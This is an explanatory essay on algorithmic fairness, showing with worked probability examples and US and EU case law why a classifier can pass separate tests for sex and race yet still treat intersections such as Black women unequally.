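# Why independent protected attributes do not guarantee a fair classifier

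## Protected attributes, classifier outputs and four kinds of independence

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses information about a person to put them in a category, such as "lend" or "refuse", or "high risk" or "low risk". Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and others to treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability, which researchers call protected attributes. Much of the field of algorithmic fairness deals with how to tell from data whether a classifier discriminates by these attributes. Most of the tests measure group fairness. An auditor sorts people into groups by a protected attribute, computes a rate for each group, such as the share who get a loan, and compares the rates.

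Everyone has several protected attributes at once. An auditor can compare women with men and, separately, Black people with white people, or she can compare Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in the 1980s. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) recounts the idea behind the term, which is that sexism and racism have intertwined effects, so the harm to Black women is more than the sum of the harms from each. How much the separate comparisons can reveal about the four combined groups is partly a question of probability. The answer depends on several similar-sounding statements about independence, so we need terms to distinguish them.

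### A hiring classifier

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications and uses a program to decide whom to invite to interview. The program reads a set of features, written X, such as years of experience, qualifications, a test score or the wording of the cover letter. Its output, written Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. The label, written Y, is what the program is meant to predict. Here it is 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 if not. In the training data, the label is whatever the firm wrote down about earlier employees, which may be a poor record of how well they worked.

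There are two protected attributes, each with two values to keep the arithmetic simple. A1 is sex (woman or man), A2 is race (Black or white), and A is the two together. People who share the same value of every attribute form an intersection, so this applicant pool has four intersections. Adding attributes makes the intersections narrower. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of white women older than 60, an intersection defined by three attributes.

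The classifier may or may not have A among its features. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022), the classifier uses only X to decide and the auditor uses only A to measure unfairness, but X and A may overlap. Deleting sex and race from the application form does not guarantee that the classifier's decisions are unaffected by them, because other features, called proxies, can carry the same information.

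### Four claims about independence

Two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". So P(Ŷ = 1 | A1 = woman) is the invitation rate among women, and U ⊥ V | W means that U and V are independent within every group of people who have the same W. We can use this notation to make four claims about the firm.

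1. The attributes are independent of each other: A1 ⊥ A2. For every pair of values, P(A1 = a1, A2 = a2) = P(A1 = a1) × P(A2 = a2). If half the applicants are women and 30% are Black, then 15% are Black women. This is mutual independence. It is a fact about the applicant pool, and it would be just as true or false if the firm had no classifier. (With three or more attributes, the product rule has to hold for all of them at once.)

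2. Each attribute alone is independent of the output: A1 ⊥ Ŷ, and A2 ⊥ Ŷ. The firm invites women and men at the same rate, and it invites Black and white applicants at the same rate. This is single-attribute parity.

3. The attributes are independent of each other given the output: A1 ⊥ A2 | Ŷ. Take only the people the firm invited. Among them, the share of Black women equals the share of women times the share of Black people, and so on for the other intersections. The same holds among the people the firm rejected.

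4. All the attributes jointly are independent of the output: (A1, A2) ⊥ Ŷ. The firm invites at the same rate in all four intersections. This is intersectional parity.

These four kinds of independence are easy to confuse, because someone could describe any of them by saying "sex and race are independent" or "the decision is independent of sex and race". Two cases show how much they can differ.

Suppose the firm invites applicants by lottery, drawing half the names from a pool of 400 Black women, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 400 white men. On average it invites 200, 50, 50 and 200, respectively. Every intersection has an invitation rate of one half, so intersectional parity holds. But half the applicants are women and half are Black, so mutual independence would require 250 Black women in the pool, and there are 400. Among the 500 people invited, independence would require 125 Black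 women, and there are 200 on average. Sex and race are therefore dependent both in the pool and given the output, even though every applicant has the same chance of being invited.

Suppose the pool has 250 people in each intersection of sex and race, and the firm invites every woman and no man. Sex and race are independent in the pool. They are also independent given the output, because everyone invited is a woman and everyone else is a man, so knowing a person's race doesn't help in guessing their sex. Yet the firm openly discriminates by sex, so neither mutual independence nor independence given the output is a standard of fairness in itself.

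### Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds

Demographic parity requires the output to be independent of the protected attribute, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. Its other names include statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking, all of which appear in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). The same paper proves that rates are equal across groups exactly when each group's share of the invitations matches its share of the pool. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants are Black and the firm invites 200 people, parity by race means inviting 60 Black applicants.

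The other two definitions use the label, and both come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Equal opportunity requires that people with Y = 1 have the same chance of the output 1 in every group, so that applicants who would do the job well are equally likely to get an interview whatever their sex or race. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people with Y = 0, which makes the full condition Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Hardt and colleagues wanted an alternative to demographic parity because demographic parity lets a firm choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and rules out even a perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, whenever Y = 1 is more common in one group than in another.

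All three definitions leave open what A stands for. Demographic parity compares two groups if A is sex, but four if A is sex and race together. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that one can always code several discrete attributes as a single attribute with one value per combination, but that this formal step does not address the distinctive disadvantages that intersectionality refers to. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by the joint value of all the attributes. It measures statistical parity by the mutual information between A and Ŷ, which is never negative and equals zero exactly when the two are independent.

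A claim that a classifier satisfies demographic parity is incomplete unless it specifies the attributes. Single-attribute parity is demographic parity for A1 and A2 separately, while intersectional parity is demographic parity for the pair. Many papers call the single-attribute version "marginal" fairness, because statisticians use "marginal" for the distribution of one variable with the others summed out.

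### Given the output or given the label

The phrase "conditional on the outcome" is ambiguous in this literature. Hardt and colleagues use "outcome" for Y, while Foulds and colleagues use it for the classifier's output, Ŷ. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, use it for both, as the "actual outcome" and the "classification outcome". "Label" is also ambiguous, since *Classification* uses it for both the classifier's output and the true values in the training data.

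Conditioning on Ŷ = 1 selects everyone the firm invited, including those who would do the job badly, while conditioning on Y = 1 selects everyone who would do the job well, including those the firm rejected. If the program makes any errors, these groups differ, and two attributes can be independent in one but dependent in the other. An auditor can identify everyone in the first group from the firm's records, but not everyone in the second, because the firm never sees rejected applicants at work. From here on, "given the output" means given Ŷ, and "given the label" means given Y.

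A second difference is that equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, concerns how decisions relate to attributes, while independence given the output, A1 ⊥ A2 | Ŷ, concerns how the attributes relate to each other among people who received the same decision.

### Two measures of disparity

Rates in real data are rarely exactly equal, so an audit needs a measure of how far apart they are. Suppose the firm invites 60% of men and 40% of women. One measure is the difference, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Another is the absolute log-ratio, |ln(0.60/0.40)|, which is about 0.405. It is zero when the rates are equal, and it is the same whichever rate is divided by the other. Under the 80% rule, a guideline in US regulations, there is evidence of adverse impact if the lower rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher rate is below 0.8, which corresponds to an absolute log-ratio above about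 0.223. Here that ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, so the firm fails the 80% rule.

A gap can be small by one measure and large by the other. Invitation rates of 3% and 1% differ by only two points, but the log-ratio is 1.10, far more than in the 60–40 case. Molina and Loiseau choose the log-ratio, partly because with many protected attributes the largest difference will be close to 1 for almost any classifier not designed to be fair, which makes it of little use for comparing two such classifiers.

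They also take the largest log-ratio over every possible output, rejections as well as invitations. With invitation rates of 60% and 40% this changes nothing, because the rejection rates are 40% and 60%, but with other rates it can change the result a great deal. Foulds and colleagues give the example of a hiring rule that accepts anyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. One group's scores average 10 and the other's average 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. The rule accepts about 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of roughly three. But it rejects 69% of the first group and under 7% of the second, a ratio of more than ten, so the log-ratio for the whole rule is 2.337.

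Single-attribute disparity is the largest absolute log-ratio of output rates between two values of one attribute. Intersectional disparity is the largest absolute log-ratio of output rates between two intersections. Either kind of parity means the corresponding disparity is zero.

### From intersections to single attributes

One direction of the relation between the two kinds of parity is simple. The invitation rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, with each rate weighted by that intersection's share of all women:

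P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Black woman) × P(Black | woman) + P(Ŷ = 1 | white woman) × P(white | woman)

Suppose intersectional parity holds, so that every intersection has the same rate r. The rate for women is then a weighted average of two rates that both equal r, so it is also r. The same calculation gives r for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants. Intersectional parity therefore implies single-attribute parity. The argument works for any number of attributes and doesn't require mutual independence, because it holds whatever the weights are. It also applies to equal opportunity if we average only over people with Y = 1.

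A similar result holds when parity is only approximate. The rates for women and for men are averages of intersection rates, so both must fall between the lowest and highest intersection rates. Foulds and colleagues use this to prove that the disparity for any subset of the attributes is never larger than the disparity across the full intersections.

Their example is a university that admits 93.1% of gender A and 86.7% of gender B among applicants of race 1, and 73.0% of gender A and 68.8% of gender B among applicants of race 2. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, but gender B has the higher rate overall, 82.6% to 78.0%, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The disparity is 0.233 for gender alone, 0.867 for race alone and 1.511 across the four intersections of gender and race, which is consistent with the theorem.

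The reversal occurs because gender and race are strongly dependent in this pool. Of the 350 applicants of gender A, 263 belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates, compared with 80 of the 350 applicants of gender B. If gender and race were independent, both genders would have the same proportion of applicants from each race, and a gender with the higher admission rate within each race would also have the higher rate overall. Mutual independence is therefore enough to rule out Simpson's paradox, but it does not guarantee a fair classifier.

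The converse question is harder. Suppose sex and race are independent in a firm's applicant pool, and the firm invites women and men at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate. Must it then invite Black women, white women, Black men and white men at the same rate?

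## The case for testing one attribute at a time, and the counterexample

A classifier can be fair on each of two independent protected attributes and still be unfair to groups defined by both, and a table of eight numbers is enough to prove it. Still, the opposite is a sensible first guess. Most work on fair classification considers a single protected attribute, as Molina and Loiseau note, and anti-discrimination law developed the same way, with separate claims for sex and race. There are good reasons for this approach, and some of them still hold despite the counterexample.

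### Why separate tests look sufficient

The practical reason to test one attribute at a time is that testing every intersection requires far more data. Molina and Loiseau say that in practice there are typically 10 to 20 attributes on which the law forbids discrimination. Suppose an auditor has data on 1,000 applicants and ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which half the applicants have. For any one attribute, she compares two groups of about 500 people, which is plenty for estimating an invitation rate. But the ten attributes together define 1,024 intersections, more than the number of applicants. Even if every applicant were equally likely to land in any intersection, about 385 intersections would be empty, and she would have no invitation rate to compare for them.

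With M binary attributes, testing one attribute at a time means comparing 2M groups, while testing every intersection means comparing 2^M. In *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) acknowledge that many people consider intersectional fairness the ideal, but argue that separate tests still measure fairness broadly and are much easier to enforce.

A short list of groups, fixed in advance, also protects the firm from an auditor who keeps searching until some group shows a disparity. Kearns, Neel and colleagues criticize separate tests in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), but they concede that nobody can demand equal rates for every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Someone has to decide which groups count, and the statute's list of attributes is an obvious limit.

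Separate tests also work well for one common kind of disadvantage. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, give the example of a minimum height for security jobs. Women are shorter than men on average, and people of some nationalities are shorter than people of others. A woman from one of the shorter nationalities faces both disadvantages, but a comparison by sex will detect one and a comparison by nationality will detect the other. Roy and colleagues call this cumulative discrimination, and they say a court that considers each ground separately can in principle remedy it.

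They contrast it with a ban on headscarves at work, which specifically affects Muslim women. Testing each attribute separately can still be useful here. If the ban drives out some Muslim women and nobody else, the employment rate falls for women as a whole and for Muslims as a whole. Harm to an intersection is also harm to every larger group that contains it, so it seems the harm should show up in at least one of the separate tests.

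Independence appears to complete the argument. It gives women and men the same racial mix, which is why it rules out Simpson's paradox, and the comparison by sex is then free of any effect of race. We can write the gap between women and men as

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man) = P(Black) × (gap among Black applicants) + P(white) × (gap among white applicants),

where each gap is the women's rate minus the men's rate. Without independence, the women's rate and the men's rate would need different weights and this simple formula would fail. So if the attributes are unrelated, and neither one affects the output, what could be left for their combination to do? Molina and Loiseau describe the same guess: if the attributes are mutually independent, the intersectional disparity should be close to the largest single-attribute disparity.

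### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

A federal court in Missouri adopted a legal version of the one-at-a-time rule in 1976. Five Black women had sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit's 1977 ruling on their appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, sets out the largely undisputed facts.

Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, as a janitor. GM conceded that until May 1970 it had kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. It blamed state laws that limited women's working hours. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none were Black. In 1970 and 1971 GM hired 17 Black women for hourly production jobs. It hired no more until 1973, when it hired 137. In January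 1974, during a recession, it cut the plant's workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to lay off the most recently hired first, and it laid off everyone hired after May 24, 1968. Every Black woman in production lost her job, which left the janitor as the only Black woman at the plant. The five women argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the company's earlier refusal to hire Black women.

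In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to consider the women's combined claim of race and sex discrimination. They could allege race discrimination, or sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". He reasoned that combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the statutes had not intended. He also warned, as quoted on a Women's History Network page, that new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box. An auditor faces the same growth in the number of groups when testing 2^M intersections.

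He then considered the sex and race claims separately. He dismissed the sex claim on its merits, partly because GM had hired women before the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (Title VII) took effect. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted another judge to hear it together with a similar suit against GM. He dismissed the race claim too after that judge declined, but left the women free to bring it again.

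The case is good evidence that a court used the one-at-a-time rule, but not that a real workforce can pass both tests. According to the appeal ruling, GM had admitted to keeping almost all women off the line, and the trial judge saw a viable case on race. An auditor with the full hiring figures might well have found a disparity on each attribute alone. People nevertheless often retell the case as a pure example of discrimination that appears only when race and sex are combined. The Women's History Network, for instance, explains the result by saying that GM did not discriminate against white women or Black men.

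The Eighth Circuit wrote that it did not entirely agree with the lower court's reasoning, but it decided the appeal on other grounds. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court had ruled that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. That ruling disposed of the Title VII claims about seniority and layoffs, and the appeals court sent the race claim back to be reconsidered. The appeals court never endorsed the "super-remedy" argument, although the case became famous for that argument after Crenshaw used the case as a leading example.

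Another appeals court soon rejected the one-at-a-time rule. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, said that a community agency in Texas had refused to promote her because of her race and sex. The trial court dismissed her claim because statistics indicated that the agency did not discriminate against Black men, according to Quimbee's case summary. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it discriminates against neither Black men nor white women.

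The Ninth Circuit went further in *Lam v. University of Hawaiʻi* (1994), recounted in Advocate Magazine's *Beyond checkboxes*. Maivân Clech Lâm, a Vietnamese woman, had twice applied for a director's post at the university's law school. The university argued that it could not have discriminated because it had considered other Asian candidates and other women. The court cited *Jefferies* and held that when someone alleges discrimination based on both race and sex, judges must consider the two together. *Lam's Legacy*, a note in the California Law Review, calls the decision the high-water mark of intersectional claims under Title VII and finds that courts have struggled to follow it in the thirty years since.

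In 2020 the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the principle to sex and age, in a suit by Colorado casino workers who had lost their jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Older Working Women Protected Against Intersectional Job Bias* (2020). The judges relied on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a Supreme Court ruling from the same year that required courts to focus on individuals rather than groups, according to HR Dive (2020). The court revived the workers' Title VII claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral policy fell harder on older women, but upheld the dismissal of their Title VII claim of disparate treatment, or deliberate discrimination, according to Justia's summary, *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020). Of the two claims, disparate impact is closer to an audit because it depends on rates rather than motives.

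European law has moved less. EU directives cover a closed list of grounds (racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation), and Roy and colleagues find that the European Court of Justice has mostly avoided the question of how they combine. In *Parris* (2016) the court did address it, and held that two grounds together cannot create a new category of discrimination where neither ground amounts to discrimination in isolation. Some member states have gone further than the EU. Spain, for example, passed a law in 2022 that explicitly covers intersectional discrimination.

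Legislators and judges decide what a statute protects. But the university's defence in *Lam* also relied on a claim that can be checked with arithmetic, namely that someone who treats women fairly and treats Asian people fairly must be treating Asian women fairly.

### A counterexample with eight cells

Molina and Loiseau give a counterexample in which the attributes are exactly independent, which is the most favorable case for testing them separately. It has two binary attributes and a binary output, so there are eight possible combinations, each with a probability of either 3/16 or 1/16.

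| | Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | Invited (Ŷ = 1) | Share of pool | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 0, A2 = 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A1 = 0, A2 = 1 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| A1 = 1, A2 = 0 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| A1 = 1, A2 = 1 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For the hiring firm, let A1 = 1 mean that the applicant is a woman and A2 = 1 that the applicant is Black. Suppose 1,600 people apply, with 400 in each intersection. The firm invites 300 of the white women, 300 of the Black men, 100 of the Black women and 100 of the white men.

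Sex and race are independent in this pool. Half the applicants are women, half are Black, and a quarter are Black women, which is 1/2 × 1/2. The other three combinations of sex and race also make up a quarter each.

The firm invites 300 white women and 100 Black women, which is 400 of 800 women. It also invites 300 Black men and 100 white men, which is 400 of 800 men. Both rates are 1/2, so sex is independent of the output. Race is too, since the firm invites 400 of 800 Black applicants and 400 of 800 white applicants. The disparity for each attribute is zero, so single-attribute parity holds.

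Yet the invitation rate is 3/4 when A1 and A2 differ and 1/4 when they match. The intersectional disparity is ln((3/4)/(1/4)) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The ratio that the 80% rule uses is a perfect 1 for both sex and race, but 0.33 across their intersections.

The formula for the gap between women and men shows where the argument for separate tests went wrong. Because sex and race are independent, the overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps within each race. Women's rate is 50 percentage points higher than men's among white applicants and 50 points lower among Black applicants. Each race is half the pool, so the average is zero, just as it would be if neither race had a gap. Black women's low rate does lower the overall rate for women, but white women's high rate raises it again.

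In the example, gender and race are not independent given the output. Of the 800 people the firm invites, half are women and half are Black. If the two attributes were independent among those invited, 200 of them would be Black women, but there are 100.

### Exclusive-or and fairness gerrymandering

The pattern in the table is a noisy version of exclusive-or, a logical operation that takes two inputs and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If one input is a fair coin toss, knowing only the other doesn't help you predict the result, but knowing both lets you determine it exactly.

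Kearns and colleagues had used a more extreme version in their example. Race and gender are independent, with half the population in each category, and the classifier gives a positive output only to Black men and white women. Men and women each have a positive rate of 50%, and so do Black and white people, but the rates in the intersections are 100% and 0%. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, illustrate the same case with a picture in which equal numbers of men and women pass, and equal numbers of Black and white people, but no Black women or white men. The table of Molina and Loiseau results if the firm tosses a coin for each applicant, applies exclusive-or on heads, and on tails tosses again to decide whether to invite. The rates in the intersections then become 3/4 and 1/4.

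Kearns and colleagues named the problem "fairness gerrymandering". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains the analogy with electoral gerrymandering, in which someone draws districts so that the results look fair while one party has a systematic advantage. Kearns and colleagues say that the problem can arise inadvertently as well as deliberately, and that in their experiments ordinary machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data. Yang and colleagues later stated the general proposition that, for a broad class of fairness measures, fairness for each attribute does not guarantee fairness across intersections.

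The example is unrealistic, since no employer wants to hire only Black men and white women. It is also less worrying than it looks, because white men, a quarter of the population, are rejected along with Black women, and a firm that rejected every white man would draw complaints. Auditors could probably rely on separate tests if hidden disparities always had to be this strange and symmetrical, but the symmetry comes from the 50–50 split and disappears when the groups are smaller.

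### What two separate tests leave open

The calculation takes a few lines. Let A1 and A2 be independent binary attributes, with P(A1 = 1) = p1 and P(A2 = 1) = p2. There are four intersections and so four invitation rates, and we can always write them in the form

P(Ŷ = 1 | a1, a2) = r + b1(a1 − p1) + b2(a2 − p2) + c(a1 − p1)(a2 − p2),

because this gives us four numbers to choose (r, b1, b2 and c) in order to match four rates. Here r is the overall invitation rate.

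Now take the average over A2 for a fixed value of A1, which is what an auditor does when she ignores race and compares the sexes. Since the attributes are independent, A2 has mean p2 among women and among men, so a2 − p2 averages to zero in both groups. The last two terms vanish and the rate for A1 = a1 is r + b1(a1 − p1). If women and men have the same rate, b1 must be zero. The same step with the roles exchanged shows that parity for A2 makes b2 zero. What remains is

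P(Ŷ = 1 | a1, a2) = r + c(a1 − p1)(a2 − p2).

An output satisfies single-attribute parity if and only if it has this form. The number c measures the interaction between the attributes on an additive scale, meaning the part of an intersection's treatment that their separate effects do not predict. Intersectional parity means c = 0. The separate tests put no limit on c, so the only constraint is that all four rates must lie between 0 and 1. The example of Molina and Loiseau has p1 = p2 = 1/2, r = 1/2 and c = −1. Exclusive-or has the same p1, p2 and r, but c = −2.

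The result changes when the minorities are smaller. Suppose that 10% of applicants are disabled and 10% belong to a religious minority, independently of each other, and let r = 0.4 and c = −0.4. People with both attributes make up 1% of applicants, and their invitation rate is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.076. The rate is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.436 for people with exactly one attribute and 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.396 for people with neither. With 100,000 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

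| | Applicants | Invitation rate | Invited | Invited if everyone's rate were 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | 1,000 | 7.6% | 76 | 400 |
| Disability only | 9,000 | 43.6% | 3,924 | 3,600 |
| Minority religion only | 9,000 | 43.6% | 3,924 | 3,600 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 39.6% | 32,076 | 32,400 |

The firm invites 4,000 (76 + 3,924) of the 10,000 disabled applicants and 36,000 of the 90,000 others, which is 40% of each group. The rates by religion are also both 40%. But someone with both attributes has less than a fifth of the chance of someone with just one. The intersectional disparity is ln(0.436/0.076), or about 1.75, well above the ln 3 of the earlier example.

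The last two columns differ by exactly 324 in every row. If the firm withholds 324 invitations from people with both attributes, it has to give 324 more to other disabled people to keep the total for disabled applicants at 4,000. It also has to give 324 more to other members of the religious minority, for the same reason. That would add 324 invitations overall, so it takes 324 from the people with neither attribute. These equal changes have very different effects because the groups differ so much in size. The invitation rate falls by more than 32 percentage points for the 1,000 people with both attributes, rises by 3.6 points for the 9,000 people in each middle row, and falls by 0.4 points for the 81,000 with neither, so people outside the small group would have little reason to complain or even notice.

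If the firm moved 400 invitations instead of 324, it would invite none of the 1,000 people with both attributes. The rate would be 44.4% for each group with only one attribute and 39.5% for people with neither, and each single-attribute comparison would still show exactly 40% on both sides. A bigger sample wouldn't help the auditor, because the single-attribute rates don't differ.

The argument that harm to an intersection must show up in the larger groups is right that the harm can disappear completely only if somebody else gains. But the firm can pass the 80% rule without anyone gaining. Suppose it rejects everyone with both attributes and invites 40% of everyone else. The rate for disabled applicants falls to 36%, against 40% for the rest. The ratio is 0.9, so the firm passes on disability, and it passes on religion too. The harm shows up as a gap of 4 percentage points, about a tenth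 of the 40-point gap for applicants with both attributes.

Pooling small groups can make an audit more misleading. Ghosh and colleagues observe that practitioners sometimes merge sparse populations into one general "protected" category. In the table above, the merged category has 19,000 people, and the firm invites 7,924 of them, or 41.7%, compared with 39.6% of applicants with neither attribute. An auditor who looked only at this comparison might conclude that the firm slightly favours minorities.

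The calculation with the 324 invitations didn't use independence. It works in any pool where all four intersections have people in them, whether or not the attributes are related, although the sizes of the intersections limit how many invitations the firm can move. So mutual independence neither causes nor prevents the gap between the two kinds of parity. An extreme form of dependence does prevent it. If one of the four intersections is empty, the firm has no invitations to move there, so it can't move any in the other three without changing one of the totals. Single-attribute parity then forces equal rates in those three.

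### More than two attributes

The same expansion works for any number d of independent binary attributes. It has one term for every subset of them, which makes 2^d terms. The term for the empty subset is the overall rate, and the rest correspond to single attributes, pairs, triples and so on. A test of a single attribute involves only that attribute's own term, because all the others average out. Parity on every attribute therefore removes d terms. Apart from the overall rate, this leaves 2^d − 1 − d terms, each an independent way for the rates to differ across intersections. There is one such term for two attributes (the number c), four for three, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten.

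A count of possibilities doesn't show how often they occur, and real classifiers aren't chosen at random. Still, a simulation by Molina and Loiseau gives some idea of what happens when nobody designs the data to pass single-attribute tests. They generated random probabilities for every combination of ten binary attributes and an output. The rate for a single attribute value is then an average over 2^9 = 512 intersections, so it is close to 1/2 even when the rates for individual intersections are not. This averaging is enough to pass the separate tests. The single-attribute disparities were so near zero that Molina and Loiseau left the estimate based on them out of their plots. They describe such data as one of the worst cases for estimating intersectional disparity from single attributes.

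Testing pairs of attributes is an obvious improvement, but a small one. Ten attributes have 45 pairs. If the classifier treats all four combinations equally for each pair, the auditor has removed another 45 terms, and 968 are left. The extreme case is the d-way parity function, which passes every test except the one on all d attributes together. "Parity" here means odd or even, and the function returns 1 if an odd number of the attributes equal 1. With two attributes it is exclusive-or.

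With three, suppose that sex, race and disability are independent and that each splits the pool in half. The firm counts how many of the descriptions "woman", "Black" and "disabled" fit an applicant, and invites her if the count is odd. A Black woman with a disability has a count of three and gets an interview. A Black woman without one has a count of two and doesn't. An auditor who compares Black women with white women, Black men and white men finds that the firm invites half of each, and she finds the same if she pairs disability with either of the other attributes. The reason is general. However many attributes the auditor fixes, if she leaves out even one, that attribute is a fair coin, and its value flips the output. (When the attributes don't split the pool in half, a rate that varies only with the product of all the terms ak − pk passes the same tests.)

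With ten attributes, the auditor could even test every combination of nine. There are ten ways to leave one attribute out, each giving 512 groups, so she would test 5,120 groups. She would find an invitation rate of exactly 50% in each, even though the firm invites everybody in 512 of its 1,024 intersections and nobody in the other 512.

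## Independence given the classifier's output

In Molina and Loiseau's counterexample, sex and race are independent in the applicant pool but not among people who received the same output. They argue that without this second kind of independence, the single-attribute disparities have no meaningful relationship to the intersectional one. They prove that when both kinds hold, an auditor can calculate the intersectional disparity exactly from single-attribute rates. The proof is short and correct, but it relies much more on one assumption than on the other, and the two are almost incompatible for a classifier that outputs only yes or no.

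### The proof of Proposition 3.1

Take d attributes, A1 to Ad, that are mutually independent in the pool and also mutually independent given Ŷ. For each attribute k and output y, let Dk(y) be the largest absolute log-ratio between the rates at which two values of that attribute receive y. Under these assumptions, Proposition 3.1 of Molina and Loiseau gives

intersectional disparity = the largest value, over all outputs y, of D1(y) + D2(y) + … + Dd(y).

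The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For an intersection a = (a1, …, ad),

P(Ŷ = y | a) = P(Ŷ = y) × P(a | Ŷ = y) / P(a).

So the invitation rate for Black women equals the overall invitation rate times their share of the people invited, divided by their share of the pool.

Each assumption then simplifies one half of the fraction. Independence given the output turns the numerator into a product of single-attribute shares, and mutual independence does the same to the denominator:

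P(Ŷ = y | a) = P(Ŷ = y) × [P(a1 | Ŷ = y)/P(a1)] × … × [P(ad | Ŷ = y)/P(ad)].

Bayes' rule also applies to each attribute alone, where it gives P(ak | Ŷ = y)/P(ak) = P(Ŷ = y | ak)/P(Ŷ = y). Substituting this into every bracket gives

P(Ŷ = y | a) = P(Ŷ = y) × [P(Ŷ = y | a1)/P(Ŷ = y)] × … × [P(Ŷ = y | ad)/P(Ŷ = y)].

Each attribute now multiplies the overall rate by its own factor. We can find the intersection with the highest rate by picking the value with the largest factor for each attribute separately, because mutual independence guarantees that every combination of values exists in the pool. Picking the values with the smallest factors gives the lowest rate. When we divide the highest rate by the lowest, the overall rate cancels and leaves a product of single-attribute ratios. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum D1(y) + … + Dd(y), and we finish by choosing the output y that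 makes the sum largest.

The result can't exceed the sum of the single-attribute disparities, but it can be smaller. One attribute may have its widest gap in invitations and another in rejections, and the formula doesn't combine gaps from different outcomes.

Suppose a firm has 400 applicants in each combination of sex and race, and invites 60% of men, 40% of women, 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The overall invitation rate is 50%, so the rate for men and for white applicants is 1.2 times the overall rate, and the rate for women and for Black applicants is 0.8 times. If sex and race are independent among the people invited, the firm invites 72% of white men (0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2), 48% of white women and of Black men, and 32% of Black women. The rate for white men is 2.25 times the rate for Black women, which is the product of the two single-attribute ratios (1.5 × 1.5). Its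 natural logarithm is 0.811, twice the 0.405 for each attribute, so an auditor who reported only the larger single-attribute disparity would miss half of the intersectional disparity on the log scale.

This example needs independence only among the people invited, because the proof handles each output separately. Molina and Loiseau note that if an auditor cares about only one output, the formula reduces to the sum of the single-attribute disparities.

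They call their assumptions "too strong conditions to actually expect" and say that these almost never hold by chance. For d binary attributes, mutual independence requires 2^d − 1 − d separate equations to hold exactly, which is 1,013 equations for ten attributes. Independence given the output requires another 1,013 for each possible output. Many real attributes are also plainly related, such as age and disability.

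### Which assumption does the work

Consider first a firm that passes the single-attribute tests exactly. The share of women is then the same among the people it invites as in the pool, and so is the share of Black people. If sex and race are also independent given the output, then for each output ŷ

P(a1, a2 | ŷ) = P(a1 | ŷ) × P(a2 | ŷ) = P(a1) × P(a2).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ŷ. Every intersection therefore makes up the same share of the people invited as of the people rejected, so the firm invites people from all four at the same rate. Single-attribute parity and independence given the output together guarantee intersectional parity.

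The calculation shows that sex and race are independent in the pool. The pool consists of the people invited and the people rejected, so an intersection that makes up P(a1) × P(a2) of each group also makes up that share of the pool. We therefore don't need to assume mutual independence, although it seemed to be the reason for trusting separate tests.

Conversely, if the attributes are independent in the pool and intersectional parity holds, then P(a1, a2 | ŷ) = P(a1, a2) = P(a1) × P(a2), so they are also independent given the output. For a firm with such a pool that has passed the single-attribute tests, independence given the output is therefore equivalent to intersectional parity. The condition helps explain the counterexample, but it saves an auditor little work. To check it, she has to count the Black women, white women, Black men and white men among the people invited, and with those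 counts and the make-up of the pool she could compare the four invitation rates directly.

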